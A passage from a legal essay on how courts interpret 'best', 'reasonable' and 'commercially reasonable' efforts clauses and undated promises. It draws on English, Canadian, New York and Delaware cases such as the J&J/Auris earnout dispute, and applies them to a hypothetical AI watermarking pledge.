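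E. Allan Farnsworth, a leading scholar of American contract law, distinguished best efforts from the duty of good faith in his 1984 article *On Trying to Keep One's Promises*. He thought best efforts was more exacting and had "diligence at its essence", and several courts have followed him. Every American contract already carries a duty of good faith, so a best-efforts clause that required nothing more would be pointless. A few courts have nevertheless treated the two as the same. Farnsworth's distinction doesn't show that "best efforts" requires more than "reasonable efforts".

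Thau would have a promise of best efforts require all reasonable steps, which is well short of "essentially everything in its power". A promise of reasonable efforts would require only one or some of those steps. This largely answers Adams's objection about unreasonable conduct, because neither promise would require it. Parties who want more can write a "hell-or-high-water" clause, which requires a party to perform whatever happens. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), a Delaware judge found that the buyer of a drug company had kept its promise of reasonable best efforts but had committed a minor breach of a hell-or-high-water clause.

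Thau answers the objection that nobody can apply degrees of effort by arguing that American courts already grade negligence and the mental states required for crimes. If a jury can decide whether a defendant acted knowingly or only recklessly, when the decision may send him to prison, it can presumably tell "best" efforts from "reasonable" ones.

The order is less settled in the middle of the ladder. The bar association's list puts "commercially reasonable efforts" below "reasonable efforts". Thau puts it level or higher, because he thinks it requires reasonable efforts plus whatever the promisor's industry customarily expects. A judge can hardly assume that two negotiators agreed on an order that the ladder's own supporters dispute. Thau would have judges presume that different wordings have different meanings, and drop the presumption where the difference came from careless drafting or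 would lead to absurd results. This approach seems workable for "best" and "reasonable", but much less so for all the variants in use.

### What English and Canadian courts required

Thau uses England and Canada to show that ranking efforts phrases can work in practice. English lawyers usually write "endeavours" rather than "efforts". In a 1911 railway case, the court said that best endeavours "do not mean second-best endeavours" and that the company must "leave no stone unturned", though within the limits of reason. Adams reads this as a reasonableness test stated in exaggerated language. He says English judges began to rank the phrases only in 1986, when one suggested that "all reasonable endeavours" was probably somewhere between "reasonable" and "best".

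Lawyers usually cite *Rhodia v. Huntsman* (2007). Rhodia had sold a chemicals business to Huntsman, and both companies had to use reasonable endeavours to get an energy supplier to accept Huntsman as its customer in Rhodia's place. The supplier wanted firmer financial backing from the Huntsman group, but Huntsman would not provide it. Julian Flaux, sitting as a deputy judge, held that Huntsman had broken its promise. Reasonable endeavours would not normally oblige a company to sacrifice its own commercial interests. But this contract specified that Huntsman must give the supplier a direct undertaking if the supplier required one, so Huntsman had to do so even if it meant sacrificing some of those interests.

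Flaux also remarked that reasonable endeavours probably required a party to take only one reasonable course, while best endeavours probably required all of them. Thau's definitions closely follow this remark. Adams points out that Flaux did not need the remark to decide the case and hedged it twice with "probably". Adams adds that a reasonable attempt at one goal may involve several tasks at once. Flaux said in the judgment that "all reasonable endeavours" might well equal "best endeavours", but at a public panel in 2016 he thought "all reasonable endeavours" meant the same as "reasonable endeavours".

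In *Jet2.com v. Blackpool Airport* (2012), the airport had promised best endeavours to promote a budget airline's services, and all reasonable endeavours to provide a cost base that suited low fares. For about four years it handled the airline's early and late flights outside its normal opening hours. The airport was losing money, and in October 2010 it gave a week's notice that it would stop. The Court of Appeal held by two to one that the airport had to keep handling those flights, even at a loss, because the airline's business depended on them. The court said that how far a promisor could protect its own finances would depend on the nature and terms of the contract. The judges did not rank the two phrases, and Adams notes that both sides had agreed the phrases meant the same thing.

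The UK Supreme Court set a limit on such sacrifices in *RTI v. MUR Shipping* (2024). MUR had agreed in 2016 to carry bauxite for RTI, which would pay in US dollars. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, and MUR suspended shipments because the sanctions would obstruct dollar payments. MUR relied on a *force majeure* clause, which excused only events the affected party could not overcome by reasonable endeavours. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any conversion costs. The arbitrators thought MUR should have accepted because the arrangement would have cost it nothing. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because MUR had a contractual right to dollars and reasonable endeavours did not require it to accept a different performance unless the contract clearly said so.

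So Blackpool Airport had to lose money, while MUR could refuse a substitute that would have cost it nothing. The difference seems to come from what each had agreed to do, not from the use of "best" in the airport's clause and "reasonable" in MUR's. The airport had promised to support the airline's business and was cutting back on the means of doing it, whereas MUR had never agreed to take euros.

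In the leading Canadian case, *Atmospheric Diving v. International Hard Suits* (1994), the judge held that best efforts is a higher obligation than reasonable effort. Best efforts means taking all reasonable steps in good faith, "leaving no stone unturned", and doing everything usual, necessary and proper for success. The limits of the duty depend on the contract, its purpose and the parties. The promisee need not prove bad faith, and can rely on evidence that the promisor could have met the standard if it had been diligent. A promisor that claims it would have failed anyway must prove this, and the proof affects only the damages.

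Adams thinks this test contradicts itself, since a promisor that has taken all reasonable steps has only been reasonable. Thau sees no contradiction if "reasonable efforts" means taking only some of those steps. Two Canadian lawyers have written that their courts apply the distinction between best and reasonable efforts "with very little difficulty". Adams suspects this is because judges end up asking what was reasonable, whichever label they start with.

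If the Canadian rule about failure applied by analogy to unsolved technical problems, a company that never tried to build a robust watermark could not defend itself by proving that nobody could have built one. Friendly was more lenient and would have cleared Falstaff on similar proof.

### Promises too vague to enforce

Adams and Thau both assume that a court can tell whether a promisor tried hard enough. There is a decent case for doubting this when the contract does not say what the efforts should achieve. A firm that promises best efforts to "promote" a product might think a leaflet is enough, while the other side expects a national campaign. If a judge picks a point in between, the judge is arguably writing the contract for them. A judge reluctant to do that may accept almost any effort, as Thau fears, and then the clause protects nobody. If courts refuse to enforce promises this vague,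 parties have a strong reason to say what they want before they sign.

New York judges have never agreed on whether to follow this reasoning. *Commercial division update* (Hall and Archer, 2023) traces the conflict through the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeal court, which sits in regional departments. In *Cross Properties v. Brook Realty* (1980), the Second Department said that earlier courts had enforced promises of best or reasonable efforts only where there was an "objective set of guidelines" to measure the efforts by, but it accepted that a court could find those guidelines in the circumstances. In *Mocca Lounge v. Misak* (1983), the same department called "a clear set of guidelines" essential.

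The First Department went further. In *Timberline v. Kronman* (2000), it required objective criteria whether the promise of best efforts was express or implied. In *StoreRunner Network v. CBS* (2004) and *Brown v. Business Leadership Group* (2008), it refused to enforce best-efforts clauses because the contracts themselves did not set out the criteria. If the criteria have to be in the contract, evidence about the industry or the promisor's past conduct cannot make up for their absence. The Second Department was slightly less strict in another 2008 case. It found no criteria in a letter of intent for a property deal, but also considered whether the circumstances could supply them and decided they could not.

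The Third Department, in *Kroboth v. Brent* (1995), had defined best efforts as pursuing "all reasonable methods". "Clear guidelines" could therefore mean criteria in the document or criteria a court could find elsewhere, and the choice between these meanings could decide a case.

Trial judges in New York's Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, generally look outside the contract. In *Maestro West Chelsea v. Pradera Realty* (2012), Justice Bransten observed that in *Van Valkenburgh*, the publishing case that Friendly relied on in *Bloor*, the state's highest court had enforced a best-efforts clause without objective criteria.

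*Glanzer v. Air Line Pilots Association* (2013) concerned a pilots' union that had promised best efforts to find someone else to pay its investment banker's fee. The contract contained no guidelines for judging those efforts, so Justice Friedman looked at how the union had negotiated for such payments under its earlier contracts with the same banker. The union might have departed from that practice, and she left for trial the question of whether it was justified in doing so.

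In *Chocolate Factory Condominium v. Chocolate Partners* (2014), a developer had promised best efforts to obtain tax benefits for a block of flats. The contract required it to file all the applications and follow the procedures described in regulations and a guidebook. The developer filed on time, but its application was incomplete and it ignored several notices about the gaps. It lost the case, and the court did not need a numerical target to find its efforts inadequate.

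Texas law also requires a promise of best efforts to include a goal or guideline, but it need not be precise. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that a promise to use best efforts to "promote, market, and sell" a company's products for three years was unenforceable, because it gave nothing to measure the efforts against. In 2002 the same court had enforced a promise to use best efforts to file a share registration "as promptly as practicable", so even a vague phrase about timing can be enough. The watermarking pledge has no such phrase, although it does name something to develop.

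Adams objects that New York's demand for clear guidelines is unrealistic, since people use efforts clauses when they cannot or do not want to be specific. The contracts scholar Gregory Klass, whom Thau quotes, similarly argues that parties who choose a fluid phrase like "reasonable efforts" over an exact one like "on or before December 31" are asking for a flexible standard. According to a leading treatise on acquisitions, "probably the overwhelming majority" of decisions enforce best-efforts promises that lack objective criteria. The English Court of Appeal also rejected Blackpool Airport's argument that its promise was too uncertain to enforce. The judges thought a promise could bind the airport even if its exact limits were hard to define in advance.

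These replies are stronger when only the level of effort is vague. A court can decide what a reasonable firm would do to get a building permit, because everybody knows what a permit is. It would have much more trouble deciding what a reasonable firm would do to make a product "safe" if nobody had said how safe, or for whom. The New York judges have a better point about promises whose goal is vague in this way.

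### How much a promisor must give up

Adams and Thau agree more than their argument about adjectives suggests. Neither would require a promisor to ruin itself, although some practitioners think a best-efforts duty ends only at bankruptcy. In practice, judges disagree about how much of its own interest a promisor must sacrifice, and the adjective in the clause is a poor guide to the answer.

Two decisions of the federal court in Manhattan took different approaches to commercial reasonableness. In *Rex Medical v. Angiotech* (2010), the court treated financial hardship as irrelevant to a promise of "commercially reasonable efforts" and said the company should save that argument "for a bankruptcy court". In *MBIA v. Patriarch Partners* (2013), the same court held that acting in a commercially reasonable manner did not require a party "to act against its own business interests". Falstaff had promised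 "best" efforts, and Friendly still let it give reasonable consideration to its own interests. A company that promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" could therefore have been held to a stricter standard than Falstaff if the judge followed *Rex Medical*.

Adams thinks that a court has to consider the promisor's resources, and that the cost of the effort must bear some rational relation to the return. Otherwise any step that made progress would be compulsory, whatever it cost. This view is sensible for a sales contract, but it leaves open whose return counts. If only the promisor's return counts, an efforts clause requires little that the promisor wouldn't have done anyway. The courts in *Bloor* and *Jet2* required promisors to do more for the other party than their own profit would have justified.

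The other real disagreement is over who sets the measure of success when the contract doesn't. Adams leaves it to the court, which asks what a reasonable person in the promisor's position would have done, though he advises drafters to include their own measure. Thau would give more weight to the parties' chosen words, but a judge applying his test must still decide which steps were reasonable. Under the strict New York view, parties who don't set a measure have no remedy.

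### One contract and three verdicts

Suppose an AI company licenses an image generator to a newspaper and promises best efforts to develop a robust watermark for its pictures. The contract sets no date and does not define "robust". Engineers know three sensible methods, and the company picks the most promising one and staffs it properly. After 18 months it has a watermark that survives cropping but not a screenshot. It could easily have afforded to try the other two methods, at $2 million each, but it has not done so. Most careful firms in its position would also have started with one method.

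Adams would probably say that the company kept its promise, because it did what a reasonable firm would have done. He would say the same if the contract had promised "reasonable efforts". Thau would probably find a breach, since the company did not try two reasonable and affordable courses. If it had promised only "reasonable efforts", one course would have been enough. A judge who followed *StoreRunner* could dismiss the newspaper's claim without considering any of this, because the contract does not say how robust the watermark must be. A Commercial Division judge would be more likely to look to industry practice or the company's earlier projects for a standard.

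Adams and Thau disagree here because a course of action can be reasonable without being required. A traveller who knows three good routes to the airport may take any of them and isn't expected to take all three. Adams could likewise argue that if no sensible firm would have paid for all three watermarking methods at once, doing so was not a reasonable step, and "all reasonable steps" did not include it. Thau's distinction matters only where a firm could sensibly have done more than a reasonable firm had to do. Such cases are probably common in research, where a company can pursue several methods in parallel and nobody knows beforehand which will work.

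Now suppose the company had given the job to one intern for a month and then forgotten about it. Adams and Thau would both find a breach, whether the contract required "best" or "reasonable" efforts. The newspaper could still lose before a strict New York judge, because the contract never defined "robust".

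## Measuring effort against the promisor's own practice or a similar firm's

Adams and Thau would both leave a judge to decide which steps were reasonable, and a judge cannot decide that from the size of the effort alone. Two judges of Delaware's Court of Chancery have ruled on promises of "commercially reasonable efforts". Sam Glasscock (2024), in *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc*, found that the drug company Cephalon had kept its promise, even though it gave up on a treatment after spending a little over $7.5 million. Lori Will (2024), in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, found that Johnson & Johnson (J&J) had broken its promise, even though it claimed to have spent more than $2.25 billion. Each judge needed a comparator, another project or firm whose efforts showed how much the promisor should have done.

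A court can compare a promisor's effort with the promisor's own usual practice or with what similar firms would do. The UNIDROIT Principles use the comparison with others, since their standard is what a reasonable person of the same kind would do. The New York judge compared the pilots' union with its own past practice by looking at how it had negotiated under its earlier contracts.

Both Delaware cases concerned an earnout, a later payment from a company's buyer to its sellers if the business meets agreed targets. Earnouts help when the two sides disagree about what a business is worth, but they put the sellers in a weak position, because the buyer runs the business after the sale and owes more if it succeeds. Sellers therefore often ask for a promise of effort. Will explains that an outward-facing yardstick generally favours the sellers, who can point to other firms that did more, and an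 inward-facing one the buyer, who can point to its own past practice.

Neither test works without a suitable comparison. In *Neurvana v. Balt* (2020), the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim under a clause that measured effort against similar companies' practice, because the seller had not identified any comparable companies.

### What J&J promised the owners of Auris

Auris was a start-up with two surgical robots. Monarch, already on the market, guided a flexible tube through the lungs to find and sample possible tumours. iPlatform, still a prototype, was meant for operations through small cuts in the abdomen. J&J was years behind schedule in developing Verb, a rival to iPlatform.

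In February 2019 J&J agreed to pay $3.4 billion upfront for Auris, and up to $2.35 billion more if the business met ten targets. Two were sales targets and eight were device approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About half of the extra money, $1.15 billion, depended mainly on iPlatform. The largest payment for an approval was $400 million, due if the FDA cleared iPlatform for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure by the end of 2021.

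Auris first proposed an outward-facing clause that would have held J&J to the efforts of a medical-device company of similar size. J&J wanted its own practice to be the measure, and assured Auris that this was the better deal because its standards were higher than the industry's. Auris accepted, but insisted on added wording that required J&J's efforts to match its "usual practice" for "priority medical device products" with similar commercial potential and at a similar stage of development.

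J&J could weigh ten factors when it set its level of effort: safety and efficacy, development risks, competing products, patents, the difficulty of getting approval, the product's regulatory status, lawsuits, recalls or halted trials, guidance from regulators, and expected profit. Like many contracts, this one forbade the buyer to act to avoid an earnout payment, but it also forbade J&J to take the payments into account in its decisions.

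### The comparison with Velys

The contract did not define "priority", so Will used its dictionary definition and looked for a product that J&J had treated as a priority. J&J identified only one, an orthopaedic robot called Velys.

| | Velys | iPlatform |
|---|---|---|
| Contest with another J&J robot | None | Against Verb, within weeks of the sale |
| Merger with another programme | None | With Verb's parts and staff |
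| First approval sought | A single use, with simple functions | A complex stomach operation |
| Staff bonuses | Cash for rapid FDA clearance | From 2020, for a different approval with a later deadline |

Four days after the sale closed, J&J's head of device research drafted a plan to assess Verb and iPlatform against each other. J&J had capped its robotics budget at $500 million to $600 million a year, and the Auris team believed that the losing robot would be dropped. iPlatform's prototype was only months old, while Verb had been through years of revisions. Auris put more than 80 people onto a 25-day series of laboratory operations, and normal development largely stopped. Its engineers patched the prototype with what their chief called "Band-Aids, duct tape, and baling wire".

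Both robots completed all seven operations, and J&J preferred iPlatform. Will held that J&J broke its promise just by holding the contest, because a company would not put a priority device through a costly contest to decide whether to keep it.

J&J then decided to add parts of Verb to iPlatform and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the project. It largely sidelined Auris's leaders and later put iPlatform under a manager who had never worked on a surgical robot. Within a year of the merger, every engineer on iPlatform's clinical engineering team had left. The judge treated merging the robots as inconsistent with priority treatment, but saw merging the teams as a continuation of the same injury, not necessarily a separate breach.

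J&J also abandoned Auris's approval strategy of getting a basic version cleared for simple procedures and adding harder ones later. It insisted on starting with gastric bypass, a more complex operation that would sell more of J&J's instruments. Auris had considered gastric bypass because it would have met two targets at once, but wanted something simpler after the contest delayed it. J&J had started with simple procedures for Velys, and its chief executive had asked for the same approach on Verb.

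In April 2020 J&J reduced the value of the iPlatform targets in its accounts to zero. The write-down, which also covered the sales targets, gave it a paper profit of $983.6 million, but J&J would still have owed the money if iPlatform had met its targets. But J&J also introduced a new bonus plan, which rewarded staff for a broader approval by the end of 2023, two years after the contract's first deadline, and left out all the other iPlatform approvals. Will found that the plan redirected the staff's work towards different goals.

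J&J replied that iPlatform had received far more money than Velys or any other device it was developing. But the $2.25 billion total included $112 million for Verb and instrument research, $90 million to buy the rest of Verb, and $89 million in legal fees, some of them for defending this lawsuit. J&J had spent a third of the total after it abandoned iPlatform. Spending attributed to a promise is therefore poor evidence of effort unless someone checks what the money bought.

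### Discretion over the route

J&J argued more broadly that the contract left it free to run its robotics business as it thought best. If the ten factors included expected profit, J&J could argue that it was entitled to choose the more profitable operation, or to combine the two robots into one good one.

The problem with this argument is that the contract fixed the purpose of the effort. J&J had promised commercially reasonable efforts "to achieve each of the Regulatory Milestones". The ten factors let it decide how much effort to make and what form it took, but the effort had to be aimed at the approvals. J&J could not abandon that work partway through and divert the resources to another project.

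J&J also knew the effects its choices would have. In September 2019, it forecast internally that combining the robots would cause a year's delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the finance chief explained that the lower figure was based on J&J paying for every Auris target in full. Another executive then told the chief executive that the valuation improved once he considered "what will also happen with contingent payment", and he approved the plan. Will found that this conduct broke both the promise of effort and the ban on considering the cost of the earnout.

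On January 12, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of her decision in a unanimous ruling (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*). Justice LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, held that the "priority" wording prevented J&J from demoting the approvals whenever profit, competition or another business concern favored doing so.

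J&J's discretion still gave it some protection, as the Monarch claims show. Monarch's urology team was 15% short of staff and partly underfunded, whereas Velys had received the money, space and people it asked for. J&J should have lost on a mechanical comparison of the two. But J&J had put Monarch's lung version first, and the urology version could not get clearance until an improved lung version had it. Will found no breach, because the lung work J&J favoured was a step towards the urology target it seemed to be neglecting.

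She was also lenient about a strategy that failed. Another Monarch target depended on a J&J catheter, and a patient had died after treatment with it in a study. J&J tried to persuade the FDA that the catheter did not need a special permit for further trials, and lost valuable time when the FDA disagreed. The judge thought this reasonable when J&J tried it, even if it looked like a mistake afterwards. (J&J had to pay damages for this target anyway, for fraud. Its chief executive had described the target as highly certain during the negotiations, and nobody told Auris about the death until after the sale.)

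A promisor can therefore make bad decisions, or give the promised work less than it gives a favoured project, without breaking a promise measured against its own practice. J&J lost on iPlatform because it repeatedly made decisions that served other goals.

### A change in the rules that the parties could have foreseen

The Supreme Court disagreed with the trial judge on one point, the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, and the sellers lost $300 million as a result. The covenant is a duty in every American contract not to defeat the purpose of the bargain. Courts can use it to fill gaps, but not to override what the parties wrote.

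Every iPlatform target required clearance through the 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In August 2019, four months after the sale closed, the FDA told J&J that it would no longer accept new surgical robots by that route. iPlatform would need De Novo review, which is for devices with no such equivalent. The contract's literal terms now made the first $400 million payment impossible to earn.

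Vice Chancellor Will filled the gap by finding that J&J had an implied duty to make the same efforts through De Novo review. The two sides had assumed that 510(k) would be available and had never discussed an alternative. J&J's own staff expected De Novo review to add only about two months. She concluded that the parties would not have insisted on 510(k) had they known it would be unavailable.

J&J raised several grounds of appeal but won only on this one, according to *Regulatory Shift Was Foreseeable* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog. LeGrow held that the covenant covers only developments the parties could not have anticipated, so the court will not supply a missing term for something they could have anticipated but failed to consider. The contract had named 510(k) repeatedly and listed FDA "developments" among the ten factors, and the FDA had been publicly signalling a change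 of policy. The agency had also told Auris in October 2018 that 510(k) might not suit iPlatform, though its doubt then concerned a lung procedure that Auris later dropped from its application.

This rule is demanding, because almost any regulatory change is foreseeable in the sense that somebody could have imagined it. The trial judge had also found that this change made little difference to the time or cost of approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors* describes the group's opposing argument to the court that the FDA's routes differ vastly in risk, cost and timing, and that a court should not impose a term to which a party would not clearly have agreed. The better reason for the result is probably that the sellers could easily have asked for "FDA approval" by any route.

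The effect on the award follows from how Will had calculated it. She did not assume that iPlatform would certainly have met its targets. She took the probabilities that each side had estimated before the sale and averaged them. For the first target J&J had estimated 85% and Auris's financial adviser 65%, which gives an average of 75%:

0.75 × $400 million = $300 million

That is the amount the reversal removed, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Mergers & Acquisitions Update* (2026). The original award, with interest, was just over $1 billion. Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm, puts the final judgment at about $811 million. The total fell by less than $300 million, probably because interest kept accruing.

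The sellers kept their damages for the later iPlatform approvals, although those also required 510(k). Once the FDA had approved iPlatform for a first use by De Novo review, later versions could have gone through 510(k) because they would have been equivalent to an existing device, iPlatform itself. De Novo review was thus a step towards the parties' written targets, which seems to be why J&J's express promise of effort covered it without an implied term.

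### When a similar firm would have stopped

Cephalon agreed to have its efforts judged against those of a similar company. In 2010 it bought a small company called Ception for $250 million, mainly to get one antibody. It agreed to pay up to $200 million more if regulators approved the antibody for asthma, and another $200 million if they approved it for an inflammation of the oesophagus. The contract gave Cephalon "complete discretion" over development, subject to commercially reasonable efforts. It defined these as the efforts of "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise", with due regard to the cost and nature of the work.

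The oesophagus treatment was already in trouble. In a trial with 228 children and adolescents, patients on the antibody reported feeling better, but so did patients on the placebo. Cephalon hired two of Ception's former staff to help rescue the programme and took three proposals to the FDA, which rejected them all. Cephalon stopped work on the treatment in 2011. Teva, a larger drug company, acquired Cephalon that October and inherited the promise.

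Teva concentrated on asthma. It spent an estimated $1 billion, won approval in 2016, and paid the sellers the $200 million due. The asthma drug sold badly because patients needed an infusion at a clinic and the label had to warn of a potentially deadly allergic reaction. Teva did not commission a study of the oesophagus treatment until December 2016. The consultants thought a trial was unlikely to succeed, and Teva decided not to restart work on it.

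The sellers sued over the unpaid $200 million. Early in the case, Glasscock had suggested that he might compare Cephalon with real companies, so the sellers offered six large drug makers as comparisons, including Sanofi-Regeneron, which had brought an oesophagus treatment to market after mixed early results. The defendants answered that Cephalon's revenue in 2010 was $2.2 billion, while the six companies' revenues ranged from about $14 billion to $48 billion. They also named companies that had given up after similar failures.

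After the trial the judge called this method "unworkable", because no other company had faced Cephalon's conditions and the proposed comparators also differed from one another. Two companies had stopped, but he used them only as supporting evidence. His main test was whether a reasonable company in the buyer's position, with the same constraints and risks, would have gone ahead in its own interest. If so, the buyer had to go ahead too. He found that even a company with Teva's resources would not have gone ahead, because approval was unlikely and profit even less likely.

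The sellers objected that this protected them only against a buyer that acted against its own interests. Glasscock more or less agreed, but thought it was all they had bargained for. They also complained that Teva, whose promise had no time limit, had done nothing for six years. He replied that they had to prove the inaction was commercially unreasonable, and that they had not. In January 2025 the Supreme Court affirmed his decision in *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc*, where Justice Traynor (2025) adopted the lower court's reasons in a single paragraph.

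### How much of the difference the yardsticks explain

The two cases differed in other ways, so they don't establish that measuring effort against the promisor's own practice is stricter. J&J's contract had no clause giving it complete discretion. The robot worked, while the oesophagus treatment had failed an important test. Cephalon's contract also let the buyer count the earnout as a cost.

The last difference can decide a case by itself. One Teva manager wrote in an email that the $200 million payment "may be the 'killer'" for the oesophagus programme. A similar remark at J&J helped prove a breach, but Glasscock treated Teva's payment as an ordinary cost that a sensible company would consider.

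Suppose that finishing a product would cost a buyer $100 million, bring in $250 million and trigger a $200 million earnout. In the notation used for Goetz and Scott's test, the buyer's own gain is

ΔP = 250 − 100 − 200 = −$50 million

A buyer with Cephalon's contract may stop, because a reasonable company would not choose to lose $50 million. A buyer that must ignore the earnout sees a gain of 250 − 100 = $150 million and has no such reason to stop. The sellers' gain, ΔR, is the $200 million payment, so ΔP + ΔR is also $150 million. A ban on weighing the earnout therefore pushes the buyer towards the decision that is best for both sides together. Goetz and Scott wanted best efforts to do this, and J&J's contract came close to their formula without using the word "best".

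Under Cephalon's contract, J&J would have had a much better defence. It could have argued that a sensible company with two expensive robots would combine them, and it could have counted the money saved on the earnout. Under J&J's contract, Teva would have had to explain why six years of neglect matched its usual treatment of a priority drug. Teva might still have won, since the ten factors in J&J's contract included efficacy and the difficulty of getting approval.

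### What each yardstick misses

Suppose a promised job needs 50 engineers, and the promisor assigns 20. Whether the promisor has kept its promise depends on what the judge compares its effort with.

| Promisor's usual number | Similar firms' usual number | Inward-facing result | Outward-facing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | Promise kept | Promise broken |
| 50 | 20 | Promise broken | Promise kept |
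| 20 | 20 | Promise kept | Promise kept |

Measuring effort against a firm's own practice excuses a firm that neglects all work of this kind. It also requires more of a company with high standards than of a careless competitor that signed the same words, which gives firms some reason to let their usual practice slip before anyone measures it. Auris's negotiators reduced the first problem with the word "priority", which held J&J to the way it treated its favoured products rather than its average one. The word would have helped much less if J&J had never treated any device well.

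Proving that a firm departed from its usual practice also takes a lot of internal evidence. The J&J trial drew on 78 depositions and 6,209 joint exhibits.

Comparing a firm's effort with that of similar firms requires less inside information, at least when those firms publish what they do. This test identifies a firm that lags behind its industry, but a firm can pass it when the whole industry does too little. Glasscock's imaginary company avoids part of this problem, because a judge could decide that a reasonable firm would do more than any real firm does. But his reasonable firm acts in its own interest, so if neglect is profitable for everyone in an industry, it will usually be reasonable by his test.

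A contract could require whichever standard is higher, which is roughly what J&J told Auris it was getting. The promisor would then be in breach in the first two rows of the table, but not in the third, where both comparators are equally poor. To cover the third, the parties would have to specify what the job needs, either the 50 engineers or a result that 20 could not achieve. If a promise names no comparator, as is common in AI safety pledges, the judge has to choose one, and that choice may decide the case.

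## What counts as a reasonable time when no date is set

The comparisons in the Delaware cases show how much effort a promisor owed, but not when the work was due. A builder can put as many roofers on a house as any good firm would and still finish too late. Judges have decided what counts as a reasonable time for an undated promise in different ways. Some start from what the parties expected when they signed, while others look back at what happened. Some rules also require the promisee to ask for performance before complaining that it is late.

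### The rule and its sources

English lawyers usually cite *Hick v Raymond and Reid* for the rule that if a contract's wording does not fix a time for performance, the law implies a reasonable one. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided the case in 1893. It was about unloading a ship, but Lord Watson, who stated the rule, thought it applied to contracts generally. Parliament later enacted it for services in section 14 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982. Hawkswell Kilvington's *No time to lose!* (2022) describes a recent case in which a court held a contractor liable under that section for not finishing its work in a reasonable time.

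The Uniform Commercial Code has the same rule for sales of goods. Section 2-309, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Absence of specific time provisions; notice of termination*, allows a reasonable time for shipment, delivery "or any other action" when the parties have not agreed on a date. Core2Learn's *Performance and Remedies* quotes an official comment that refers readers to the Code's opening article for the meaning of "reasonable time". Under section 1-205 of that article, a reasonable time depends on the nature, purpose and circumstances of the action.

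California's version has a separate rule for acts that can be done instantly, such as paying money. Under section 1657, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025), such an act is due as soon as it is clear exactly what the person must do. If AI pledges were California contracts, a pledge to give $10 million to a named university would be due almost at once, but a pledge to "support research" might never become exact enough for this rule to apply. Judges can be less strict about payment. In *McElwee v. Beckwith*, a 1926 California land case, the trial court apparently thought 30 days was a reasonable time for the buyer to pay.

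Under the Trans-Lex rule, the reasonable time begins when the parties conclude the contract, so a promisor cannot usually argue that it begins only when the promisor starts work. Trans-Lex lists the civil codes of China, France and Japan among its references.

A missing date does not make a contract too vague to enforce. In *Patel v. Liebermensch* (2008), the Supreme Court of California reversed an appeal court that had refused to enforce an option to buy land because the option did not specify when or how the buyer would pay. Courts have supplied missing dates much more readily than New York's stricter judges have supplied a missing measure of effort.

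### Burnside and the entire-agreement clause

Many contracts contain an entire-agreement clause, which declares that the document is the whole agreement between the parties. In *Burnside against Promontoria (Chestnut) Limited* (2017), Lord Clark of Scotland's Court of Session rejected the argument that such a clause excludes an unwritten deadline.

William Burnside, a property developer, owed Clydesdale Bank £2,688,325. In August 2012 the bank agreed to "arrange and facilitate the sale" of his 26 properties in the Scottish Borders, keep the proceeds, and treat the debt as extinguished once everything had sold. Until then, Burnside had to manage the properties and hand over the rent, minus approved maintenance costs. The bank transferred its rights to a company called Promontoria in 2015. In 2016, with the properties still unsold, Promontoria tried to end the agreement because Burnside had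 not paid over the rent. He replied that the bank and Promontoria had broken the agreement first by taking too long to sell.

Promontoria argued that the entire-agreement clause excluded any implied deadline, and that Burnside had no real interest in how long the sale took because the debt would disappear either way. Clark thought the clause did not remove the duty to perform in a reasonable time, because that duty was already part of the agreement. Only wording that excluded the implied term, or the basis for implying it, would have removed the duty.

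Clark also distinguished this duty from terms that judges read into a particular contract because the deal would not work without them. The law adds a reasonable time to contracts generally, so Burnside did not have to show that his contract needed one. If he had needed to, Clark would have accepted that managing 26 properties gave Burnside a good reason to want the sale to go ahead.

Burnside had not named a date on which the bank or Promontoria broke the agreement. Clark did not require one, because Burnside was in effect saying that a reasonable time had passed, whatever its exact length. On this reasoning, someone complaining about an undated promise can show that the promisor is late without defending an exact deadline.

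Burnside had not yet won, though, because Clark left the question of breach for a hearing on the evidence. Clark noted that a reasonable time can sometimes last for years and that a poor property market might justify a delay. The case was still going on in July 2018, according to the law firm Lindsays.

### What the parties expected when they signed

The New Jersey Courts' *Time of Performance Where Contract Is Silent* (1971), a model jury instruction, directs jurors to decide how much time the parties intended, considering what the parties had in mind when they made the contract. Justice Holt stated much the same rule for the Arkansas Supreme Court in *Excelsior Mining Company v. Willson* (1944).

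On 21 January 1943, J. O. Willson agreed to buy up to 1,200 tons of "chats", gravelly waste from a mine, for 35 cents a ton. He had to haul it away, and planned to sell it to the state highway department and pay the mine from the proceeds. By June he had not moved any. The mine had spent about $700 on screening machinery, because the department wanted clean gravel, and had arranged to sell the department 650 tons directly. Willson sued, and the trial judge awarded him $150.

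The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the award because Willson had not performed in a reasonable time. The mine's president testified that Willson had assured him he could start removing the waste within two weeks, which was good evidence of what the two sides expected. Holt also relied on what happened over the next five months. Waste was piling up at about 450 tons a month and getting in the way. Willson had tried only one customer, and admitted he would otherwise have sold to "no one". When asked how much longer the mine should have waited, he said he had not thought about it.

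So even a court that starts from the parties' expectations may end up judging the promisor's later conduct. Starting there is attractive because both sides can estimate the deadline in advance, and the promisor cannot extend it by running into trouble. Michael Howard's *Open Terms Relating to Time in Contracts for the Sale of Goods* (1973) quotes a strict version of this approach from an 1868 English case, *Ford v. Cotesworth*. Justice Blackburn said that if performance depends entirely on the promisor, he must pay for the damage even when an unforeseen cause outside his control prevents him from performing in a reasonable time.

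Howard disagrees with Blackburn and would take into account later events that the promisor could not control. The parties' expectations can also be hard to find. People often leave out a date because they never discussed one, so a court that looks for their shared intention may have to invent it.

### What actually happened

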